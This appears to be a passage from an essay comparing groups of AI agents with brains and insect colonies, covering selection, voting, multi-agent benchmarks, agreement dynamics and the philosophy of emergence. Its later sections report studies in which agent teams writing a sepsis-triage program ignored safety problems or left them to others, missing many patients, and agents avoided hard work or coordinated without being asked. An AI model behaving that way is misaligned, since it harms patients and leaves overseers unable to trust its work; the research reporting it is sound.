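Developers can also train a team on its joint result. They score the team as a whole and keep the changes to the weights that raise the score, which is the kind of selection the objection requires. Where all members share the same weights, each change affects every copy, much as a mutation in a fertilised egg affects every cell of the body. Joint training therefore answers the objection directly, but only for teams trained this way.

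It also has the problem that one score for the whole team doesn't show which member deserves the credit, and an idle agent gets the same reward as the others. In a team of ten equally productive agents, a change that improves one agent's work by 10% raises the total by only 1%, which random variation can easily hide. Natural selection on colonies has the same problem, since a colony's survival doesn't depend on any single worker.

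Design and selection can also work together. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, automatic tests score the new versions, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes. Mutations in nature are blind, but a language model can read the program and the earlier scores before suggesting a change. The same method could select the instructions and communication rules of a team of agents. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry that describes evolutionary searches over prompts and whole models as steps toward open-ended evolution in AI.

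The outcome of such a process depends on who decides which versions survive. Müller and his colleagues distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people decide, from "ecosystem" settings, which are open. A breeder can select teams that do a job well, but in an ecosystem the systems that spread are those that are good at spreading, whether or not they are useful to anyone. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction especially useful but want regulators to have measurable thresholds. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that Müller and his colleagues overstate how close AI is to an ecosystem setting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that the possible harm is serious enough to justify precautions before anyone is certain. People still decide which versions of most present-day agent teams to keep.

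### Order that nobody selected

The biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that some order, which he called "order for free", needs neither a designer nor selection. He simulated networks of genes that are either on or off, where each gene responds to others by a rule chosen at random. A network of 100 genes has about 10³⁰ possible states. If every gene responds to all the others, the network typically passes through hundreds of trillions of states before it repeats. But when each gene responded to only two others, Kauffman found that networks often settled into a cycle of about ten states.

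This is knowledge-out emergence. Krakauer and colleagues likewise describe self-organised structure as coming "for free". Kauffman thought selection then refines patterns that would have appeared anyway.

Groups of artificial agents organise themselves too. Around generation 100, the copies in Takata and colleagues' experiment formed swarms much like those of ants, with some staying in one area while others roamed, although no network had encountered another during its evolution. But self-organisation can also be harmful. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the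 crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched.

The agents' choices were very orderly, but the order did not help them. Hopfield's networks with random weights also settled into stable states that stored nothing. Self-organisation can explain why a group has a pattern, but explaining why the pattern is useful usually also requires design, learning, selection or luck.

### Origin and ability

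If engineers design one group of agents and an evolutionary search produces another with identical weights, instructions and channels of communication, the two groups will perform equally well in the same conditions. What a group does depends on its units, their interactions and their surroundings, so its history matters only through its effects on these.

Gardner and Grafen similarly distinguish adaptation from optimality. A trait may be far from the best possible even if selection shaped it for the good of the group, and one that arose for other reasons may help the group a great deal. Williams's test therefore shows why a group has a trait, but not how well the group will perform.

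The objection does succeed against one inference, that a group of agents will organise itself well because ants do. Ants have a history of selection that the agents lack, so expecting this of agents would require evidence about the agents themselves or a history of joint training.

A collective's history of selection is also evidence of how it will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Argentine ants have coped with floods, droughts and rival colonies for millions of years, so they will probably cope with the next ordinary flood. This evidence has limits, as the circling army ants showed. A new team of agents has usually passed only a few tests, and one added sentence made Ezaki and colleagues' agents block a road.

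## Do groups of AI agents become more capable than their members?

A new team of AI agents may have no history of selection behind it, but researchers can still test whether it works. The test needs the right comparison. A group can easily do better than its average member and still be useless to someone who could have asked the best member instead. A group is therefore more capable than its members only if it beats the best of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write this condition as:

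$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is what agent i achieves alone on problem x, and g is what the group achieves when its n members interact through the structure $\mathcal{I}$. Brains pass this test easily, because a single neuron cannot recognise a face. The test is much harder for groups of AI agents, because a single language model can already do much of what people want from a group.

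### What a vote can add

The simplest way to combine opinions is to vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved that if voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is right more often than any single voter. For example, if eleven independent agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

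This is better than any of the eleven, but worse than an agent that is right 80% of the time. If such an agent replaces one of the eleven, the majority is right 79% of the time, so asking that agent alone would still be slightly better. If the group can identify its best agent and give it three votes, the figure rises to 83%.

Copies of one model gain less from voting because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of eleven copies is right 99% of the time on the easier half, but voting lowers accuracy on the harder half to 25%. Overall, the majority is right 62% of the time, a gain of less than two points, compared with fifteen if each copy had a 60% chance of being right on every question.

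Discussion can make the agents' errors even more alike. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error* (2026) describes experiments in which social pressure made an agent less accurate, even when the agents influencing it reasoned well. In thousands of simulated debates, agents also tended to move towards the larger group, and an agent that changes its answer only because it is outnumbered adds no new information to the vote.

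A group also uses more computation than one member. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* therefore proposes a stricter measure, the collaboration gain:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}$$

$\Phi_M$ is the team's performance, and $\Phi_S$ is the best that a single agent can do with the team's whole budget. Suppose one agent solves 50% of a set of problems, a team of ten solves 60%, and a single agent that makes ten attempts and keeps the best solves 65%. The collaboration gain is then 60/65, or about 0.92. The team does better than any of its members, but one agent would solve more problems with the same budget.

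### Two million agents without a plan

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. Li and colleagues tested it in April 2026, when it had over two million agents. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, posted three kinds of tasks and left the other agents to respond.

The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the limits of what AI models could then answer. Li and colleagues compared the discussions with two of the models that most often power Moltbook's agents, each working alone:

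| | All 2,158 questions | The 35 questions that received comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| At least one comment had the right answer | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| The discussion as a whole reached the right answer | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The first column mostly reflects a lack of discussion, since 98.4% of the posts received no comments. The second column is a fairer comparison, but it is based on very few answers. GPT-5.2 got five questions right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven, and the discussions produced correct answers to three. These results show no collective advantage, but the numbers are too small to show that discussion did harm.

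Li and colleagues classed 76.5% of the comments as superficial or irrelevant. They also removed the explicit answers and gave the remaining comments to nine models as hints. Three models did better with the hints, one did the same and five did worse.

The second kind of task required only simple arithmetic, but the agents had to gather the facts from several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while separate comments gave the number of games per year and the points per game. Of the 103 posts of this kind, 93 received no answer. The other ten posts received twelve attempted solutions, and eleven were correct. The third task was to read the last number in a discussion and post the next one. Other agents ignored 35 of the 50 counting posts, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the rest continued the count correctly.

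This is strong evidence against the idea that large numbers of capable agents are enough. It is much weaker evidence of what the agents could do if they tried, because nobody had asked them to solve problems for strangers, and people would also ignore most exam questions posted in public.

Motivation does not seem to be the only problem. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports results from Silo-Bench, a test in which each agent has part of the information and the group can succeed only by combining it. In more than 1,600 runs, the agents communicated actively but often failed to turn their messages into a correct answer. On the hardest tasks, groups of fifty or more never succeeded. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) finds that models which write fluent posts cannot sustain a discussion among several parties.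 It contrasts them with ant colonies, whose abilities it attributes to the network of pheromone trails rather than to the sophistication of individual ants.

### Teams that somebody designed

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to improve a group. One is to use a stronger model or give it more time to think, and the other is to change the rules about what each agent observes and whom it reports to. Changing the rules seems more promising for a group like Moltbook, where capable agents rarely build on one another's work.

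In a very simple design, copies of one model speak in turn. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this design with one to eight agents. Each agent read everything the others had written, and after three rounds the first agent gave the final answer. Models with seven or eight billion parameters never did better in a group than alone. Models about ten times larger often improved at first as the group grew, then got worse.

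Longer conversations could have caused the decline, since models can lose track of long texts. To check this, the researchers added meaningless filler so that every group read the same amount. In abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. These figures are rough because there were only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the rise from two agents to four was only six more correct answers out of 51.

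On philosophy questions, one model's accuracy fell as agents joined the group, then partly recovered in larger groups. The researchers found that repeated agreement had outweighed earlier mistakes. This recovery is closer to majority voting, as Condorcet described it, than to agents learning from one another.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT, is the broadest comparison of designs, covering 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so the results come close to measuring collaboration gain. In some teams the agents worked separately, in some they exchanged messages as equals, and in others a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. A fourth design combined a coordinator with direct messages between the other agents.

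The results ranged from a relative gain of 80.8% to a relative loss of 70.0%, so a single agent's score of 30% would become 54% in the best case and 9% in the worst. The largest gain was in financial analysis by a team with a coordinator. This work is easy to divide because a company's sales, costs and debts can be studied separately. The largest loss was in a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones. Every team design scored at least 39% lower than a single agent on that task. When a team has a fixed budget, each member gets only a fraction of it, and when the steps must follow one another, the agents spend much of that fraction explaining what they have done.

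Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A weak agent leaves plenty of room for improvement, but with a strong one the losses from coordination can exceed the remaining gain. The ant colonies that beat single ants at a difficult perceptual task and lost to them at an easy one may be a similar case. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it accounts for little more than a third of the variation in results. The model was better at predicting which design would do best, and was right for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had kept aside to test it.

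Checking also limited errors. They grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work before combining it. To see how this can happen, suppose that ten agents each write one part of a program and that each part works 95% of the time. The program needs all ten parts, so it will work only 60% of the time. If a coordinator catches and repairs three out of four faulty parts, it will work 88% of the time.

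Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how engineers at Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, first gave all their agents equal status. The agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

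The engineers then divided the agents into planners, which studied the program and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without considering the rest. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. With this structure, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code. The engineers had also added an agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused delays and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

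This is an impressive change from the first design, but it isn't a clean test of capability. Lin compares one team with another, not with a single agent given the same budget and several months to work. The number of lines is also a poor measure of the browser's quality. The experience clearly supports the claim that a well-organised group can finish a large project sooner, but it doesn't settle Naam's doubt about harder problems.

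### Where groups have gained

The best recent evidence of a collective advantage without assigned roles comes from SwarmWorld, an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT (summarised in Envisioning's *SwarmWorld*, 2026). Hundreds of identical agents in a simulated world could gather materials, build devices and write programs to control them. The researchers then removed the agents and tested whether the devices kept working through disturbances that the agents had never encountered.

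Some agents became explorers, while others built devices, maintained them or coordinated the work. They learned from one another mostly by examining existing devices, and could rerun a device's control program without working out how to write it. This resembles the way ants use trails, except that a program can store a complete method.

The comparison was demanding because it set these societies against the best results of many agents working alone. The societies produced a wider and more robust range of technology, but the isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best device. Someone who needs only one excellent device may therefore do just as well with many separate attempts.

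Groups also have an advantage when no member has all the information. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and two others tasks they could complete alone. All the agents could write to a shared store, but nobody had told them that others used it or asked them to cooperate. Agents in this situation can still coordinate through the store. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) found that agents can improve their results by choosing to exchange information. Morris (2026) recounts in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that in July 2026, outside planned experiments, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately began to act together.

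These cases show that agents can do better by sharing what they know, sometimes without being told to. The results are consistent with Silo-Bench, where agents also communicated readily, but combining fifty pieces of information correctly is much harder than exchanging two halves of a calculation.

### A thousand agents that agree

Many reports of AI groups coordinating themselves are about agreement, which is a different ability. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studied agreement in groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose again.

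For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the same formula:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big]$$

Here m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

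Suppose that 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% probability of choosing this opinion, which is less than its current 60% share, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3, the probability is 77% and the majority tends to grow. The dividing line is β = 1. The same formula describes how atoms align in a magnet.

Complete agreement needs a stronger force. When all N agents agree, each switches with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$ when its turn comes. If every agent takes one turn, the expected number of switches is below one only when β is above roughly (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The largest group that could agree in a reasonable time was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above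 the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

Some of these groups of agents were larger than the 150 to 300 people who can usually coordinate without formal rules. But the agents only had to read a list and choose one of two meaningless options, whereas people in groups that size have to maintain relationships and settle real disagreements. Neither option was correct, so the best-member test doesn't apply. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), Giordano De Marzo says the study shows "a basic ingredient" but doesn't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

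When there is a right answer, the same tendency to agree can spread a mistake. University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* mentions a follow-up study in which groups of agents agreed completely on wrong decisions. Agreement therefore shows that a group can act as one, which is useful only if the group also has a way to choose well.

### A debate inside one model

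A single model might already have some of the benefits of a group. Kim, Lai and colleagues claim in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that models that write out their reasoning do so partly by simulating a conversation between different perspectives. Evans and colleagues base their forecast partly on this idea.

Kim and colleagues compared how two reasoning models and ordinary models worked through 8,262 problems. The reasoning models more often asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views, even when the texts were equally long. This could mean that conversation improves reasoning, or only that better models write in a conversational style.

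To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues found a pattern in a model's internal activity that tends to appear with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversations. They then strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model played a game of combining several numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5, 6 and 2, the model can't make 26 as (3 + 5) × 2 + 6 + 4 because it has no 4, so it has to try something else. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

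This is good evidence that the pattern affects reasoning, but perhaps not by starting a conversation. Strengthening a random conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the large gain seems specific to surprise. A model that writes "Oh!" or "Wait" may be more likely to check its work. Strengthening the surprise pattern did make the model check results and abandon failed approaches more often.

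In their statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed a little over a fifth of the effect to such habits and counted the rest as a direct effect of the conversational pattern. But another language model identified the habits by reading the text, so the direct effect would include any checking that left no clear trace there.

Kim and colleagues also trained small models with rewards only for correct answers in the proper format. The models began to question themselves and change perspective more often, although neither behaviour was rewarded. Models first trained on conversations improved faster than those first trained on monologues, mainly early in training. These results make it more likely that the conversational form is useful, at least for discovering good habits of reasoning.

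*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues more generally that a model's written reasoning often isn't what produced its answer, especially when copies of one model debate. The experiment on surprise partly answers this objection, because it changed activity inside the model as well as the text. But the perspectives all share the same weights, and nobody can remove one and test how well it does alone, so the best-member test cannot show whether such a model is really a society.

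### Groups that behave differently from their members

A group can also tend to behave differently from its members, whether or not it is more capable. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a word-choosing game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Every agent remembers its last five rounds, and nobody asks the group to agree on a single word.

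Nearly all groups settled on one word, but it was not always the word their members preferred at first. Some groups strengthened their members' initial preference, a few reversed it, and others developed a preference although their members started with none. Lone agents using Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more came to favour "gay". Agents using four different models started with almost the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his".

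A preference can appear among agents that showed none at first, because they respond to their experience. Suppose an agent picks "her" and "his" equally often when it has no memory of earlier rounds, but after a mismatch is slightly more likely to repeat "her" than "his". This difference doesn't show in the first round but affects every later one. A test of agents without memories would miss it, but tests that included memories could predict it.

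Larger groups were more predictable, because chance had less influence on them. Above a certain size, every group that agreed chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. Someone who tested a small group many times could therefore see mixed results and wrongly conclude that a large group would have no bias.

The game has no practical consequences, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that responsibility can get lost in a group too. They asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to detect at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500.

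The agents could not achieve both goals, so they had to decide which mattered more. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445.

A single agent using Claude Mythos Preview gave much higher priority to detecting sepsis than a team of the same agents, made up of a manager and eight programmers. The team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, so it missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task does not guarantee safe behaviour on others.

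The team's programs also saved money, but its members seem not to have chosen this trade-off deliberately. Each programmer was responsible for one part, and agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole program was safe. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. Cursor's agents of equal rank had also avoided responsibility for the hardest work.

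Having a manager did not prevent this. A manager that only divides up the work can leave nobody in charge of the result. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what the whole system had to do to be safe and give one programmer authority to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to about the same level of safety as a single agent.

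### Units that are not simple

Unlike neurons, the agents in all these studies can do a great deal alone, which is the most important difference between AI groups and brains. When a team solves a problem, one of its members might have solved it alone, so better models can make it harder for a team to outperform its best member.

In a narrow setting, a language model can behave like a simple unit. One number was enough to describe how De Marzo's agents followed the majority. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) treats each query to a model as a particle that sees only its neighbours, and finds that these particles can form ordered patterns. But these experiments remove nearly everything else that an agent could respond to. An agent that finds a flaw in another agent's plan is responding to the plan's content rather than to a majority,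 and its behaviour can't be described as briefly.

Using language models as simple units is also wasteful. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, had language models follow the rules of Reynolds's boids, and the simulation took about 300 times as much computing time as the ordinary version.

The agents' abilities may even hinder collective order. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) let 25 agents draw on a shared canvas, each controlling its own square. Without restrictions, they made elaborate individual drawings that did not fit together. Shared forms appeared only after Auber limited how much the agents could say about the canvas, which gave them a reason to simplify. The experiments were small and exploratory, but the result makes sense because capable agents can do many things besides coordinate, unlike boids, whose few simple rules lead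 them to flock.

Zomer and De Domenico (2026), in *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, also distinguish agents that reason and communicate from particles that only follow formal rules. Human organisations are a better comparison for such agents than neurons are. A company's members are already intelligent, and its success depends partly on how it divides work, checks results and assigns responsibility. Cursor's planners and the programmer with authority over safety have counterparts in a company. A successful company or team of AI agents shows that organisation can make intelligent members more effective, but it is not evidence that intelligence can emerge from members that have none.

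## Does the collective level explain anything the units do not?

A journalist can explain why a company failed without listing what each employee did, even though the company acts only through its employees. That explanation might only be a convenient summary, or it might identify a cause we would miss in the full list. The same question applies to brains, colonies and groups of AI agents, and people who disagree about it are often trying to explain different things.

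### Problem, procedure and parts

The neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

Suppose a computer chip adds 3 and 1. The problem is to find the sum of two numbers. The procedure is to write them in binary, as 11 and 01, and add them column by column from the right. The right-hand column gives 0 and carries 1, the next column does the same, and the result is 100, which is binary for 4. The parts are transistors, tiny switches that turn one another on and off. Someone who does this sum in binary with a pencil uses the same procedure with different parts. A child who counts on from 3 using a finger solves the same problem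 by a different procedure.

The claim that brains and colonies "do the same thing" is incomplete unless it specifies whether they solve the same problem, use the same procedure or obey the same equations. An ant colony and a hiker with a map can both find the shorter of two paths, but the hiker compares distances, while the colony's pheromone builds up faster on the shorter path. Honeybee swarms and monkeys' brains decide by similar procedures, but their problems may differ, since a monkey has to report the true direction of moving dots and a swarm only needs to find a good home. A piece of iron obeys almost the same equations as a Hopfield network, but it isn't solving a problem.

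Knowing that two systems use the same procedure helps us predict their behavior more than knowing that they solve the same problem. If a swarm decides the way a brain does, for example, raising its quorum should make its decisions slower and more accurate. But if we know only that a team of AI agents and a brain can both solve an equation, we have no reason to expect them to make similar mistakes.

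### A fully known microprocessor

Scientists often hope that enough data about the brain's parts will let them understand its procedures. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope on the MOS 6502, a chip in the Apple I and other early computers. Engineers had already photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip, and treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

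Engineering students learn that such a chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might add the contents of two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this explanation.

They first removed one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might have wrongly concluded that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. These transistors do simple jobs such as adding, and the program in memory determines which game runs.

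Recordings of the chip's activity were just as misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. The average activity of whole regions showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. In another analysis, one region counted as influencing a second if the first region's past activity helped to predict the second's. This correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but when the chip ran the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

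The last method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns. Some closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but someone who knew only about them would not know that the chip was following instructions.

The description of the units was complete, since the simulation could run the games. It was enough for prediction, but no one could tell from it which of the many patterns in the data mattered. Developers of AI groups may have a similar problem, because they can record every message between the agents and still not know why a project went wrong.

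Methods that fail on a chip might still work on a brain, because the two are built differently. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Neurons work in parallel, have far more inputs than transistors, and can sometimes take over from damaged neighbours. Jonas and Kording answer that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it has only one type of transistor, no randomness and no missing data.

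This answer is fairly convincing, but a general-purpose chip is in one respect harder to understand than a brain. It uses the same circuits for every game, while a fly has particular circuits for feeding and grooming. That may be why Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly's brain did so well. Jonas and Kording suspect that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Their experiment therefore shows that complete data about the units can be insufficient for understanding, but not that the same methods must fail on brains.

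### The exclusion argument

Even someone who understands the chip's procedure perfectly might wonder whether the procedure causes anything. The transistors' states, together with their wiring and inputs, already settle what they will do next. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument, mainly in discussing whether mental states can cause actions. Applied to a swarm of bees, it goes as follows:

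1. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to bring it about.
2. A swarm's decision to leave depends entirely on the physical states of its bees, but is not the same thing as those states.
3. An event does not normally have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
4. So the physical states of the bees do all the causal work when the swarm leaves, and the decision does none.

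The third statement has exceptions, such as a man killed by two bullets that strike at the same instant. But it would be very strange if every decision of every swarm were a coincidence like that.

The physical cause in the first statement includes all the bees, with their positions and their effects on one another, so the argument doesn't imply that individual bees explain what the swarm does. Kim accepted that a whole can have powers that none of its parts has, as a ten-kilogram table does. He argued against the idea that a further, more abstract state of the same whole causes anything beyond what the physical state already causes.

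If the argument is sound, it seems to apply to neurons and ants as much as to brains and colonies, because the units also have parts. Bees consist of cells, and cells consist of atoms. As the neuroscientist Hoel (2025) notes in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, causal powers would then seem to "drain away" to the lowest level of physics. So nobody can use this argument to show that the units are real causes and the collective is not.

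Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, starts from the appearance that many large-scale things depend on their physical parts but also have effects of their own. According to *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation*, she thinks only two strategies can defend this appearance. One leads to strong emergence, in which the whole has new powers, so physical causes are not always enough on their own. The other leads to weak emergence and denies that the higher-level cause competes with the physical one.

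Two well-known replies make the second strategy more plausible. The first is multiple realisation, the idea that very different physical states can count as the same higher-level state. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that an octopus and a human could both be in pain although their nervous systems are very different, so pain cannot be a single type of brain state. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. People can pay with banknotes, cheques or strings of shells, so an economic law about payments is not a law about any one kind of physical object.

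Suppose a swarm leaves when 20 of its 300 scouts are at the same site. There are more than 10³⁰ possible groups of 20 scouts. A list of all these groups would predict the departure correctly, but it would leave out the fact that they are all the same size. Bedau similarly warns that a full explanation in terms of the units can obscure a simpler one that also applies to systems with different units and rules.

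Kim replied that in each case, the higher-level state has only the powers of the physical state that realises it. The quorum on Tuesday can do only what those 20 bees can do. This is a good reply to the claim that the quorum has extra powers, but it doesn't answer the explanatory point, because listing the groups still doesn't show what they have in common.

James Woodward's work suggests a different reply. On his account, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. If an experimenter replaces one of the 20 scouts with another, the swarm still leaves, but if the experimenter removes ten, it stays. The outcome therefore depends on how many scouts there are rather than which ones.

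Woodward argues that it is unreasonable to require an experiment that changes the number of scouts while keeping every bee where it is, because the bees' positions determine that number. This answers the possible objection that the individual bees may explain everything, since nobody can change the number of scouts without changing which bees are there.

Whether the exclusion argument succeeds therefore depends on what "cause" means. If a cause has to produce its effect, the bees may well produce all of it, leaving the quorum no causal role. But the quorum is a cause, and often the most useful one to mention, if a cause is anything that would change the effect if it were changed. This second meaning seems more relevant to the study of collectives because experiments test for causes in this sense.

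### Hoel's causal emergence

Hoel and two colleagues proposed in 2013 that one can calculate which level has the stronger causes. They used a quantity called effective information, which measures how much a system's present state tells us about its next state if an experimenter sets each state equally often:

$$EI = H(\text{next state}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\text{next state} \mid \text{state } i)$$

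Here n is the number of states and H is uncertainty in bits. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ N.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives the example of a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and it never leaves the fourth. If all four states are equally likely now, they are also equally likely at the next step, so the entropy H of the next state is 2 bits. The remaining uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if we know the system is in one of the first three states, and zero if we know it is in the fourth. The average is ¾ × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

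We can merge the first three states into one state, A, and call the fourth B. Each state then always leads to itself. If A and B are equally likely, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the present state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. The merged description has less detail but more effective information than the four-state description, which Hoel calls causal emergence.

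He compares this with sending a message over a noisy line. Using the four states as symbols sends 2 bits per step, but noise scrambles three of the symbols. Using only A and B sends 1 bit per step without errors. Merging the states loses detail but removes more noise.

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, dismissed the result as a "normalization issue". The calculation treats the four states as equally likely at the lower level, but A and B as equally likely at the higher one. These assumptions don't match, because if the four states are equally likely, A has a probability of ¾. Aaronson used an example with eight states, but the same thing happens with four:

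| Starting probabilities | Information with four states | Information with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ for each of the four states, so ¾ for A and ¼ for B | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ½ for A and ½ for B, so ⅙ for each of the first three states | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In both rows, the higher level has no advantage. It can never have one when the probabilities match, because the exact state determines the merged state. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which Hoel co-wrote, accepts that the gain in overall effective information disappears when the calculation uses the states' actual probabilities. It finds that gains remain under other measures of causation.

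Hoel defends equal probabilities by pointing to how people test causes. To find out whether a switch controls a light, an experimenter tries both positions without weighting them by the number of atoms involved. This is sensible for a switch, but when we compare two levels, part of the difference in their scores may come from testing them differently.

Eberhardt and Lee make a related criticism in *Causal Emergence* (2022). They argue that the equal probabilities come from outside the system, and that an intervention on a merged state can be ambiguous if the states within it have different effects. Raising a patient's total cholesterol, for example, may do more or less harm depending on which type of cholesterol rises.

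Hoel later admitted in *Now published* that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws". His revision, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (*Patterns*, 2026), uses a score between 0 and 1. The score is high if each state reliably leads to one next state and different states lead to different next states. In the information-based version, the score equals the number of bits divided by the most the description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

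The four-state description then scores 0.81 / 2, or 0.41, and the merged one scores 1. If the probabilities match as in the first row of the table, the scores are 0.41 and 0.81, so Aaronson's objection does not remove the gain. But in that case both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, and the merged one scores higher only because less of its detail is useless for prediction.

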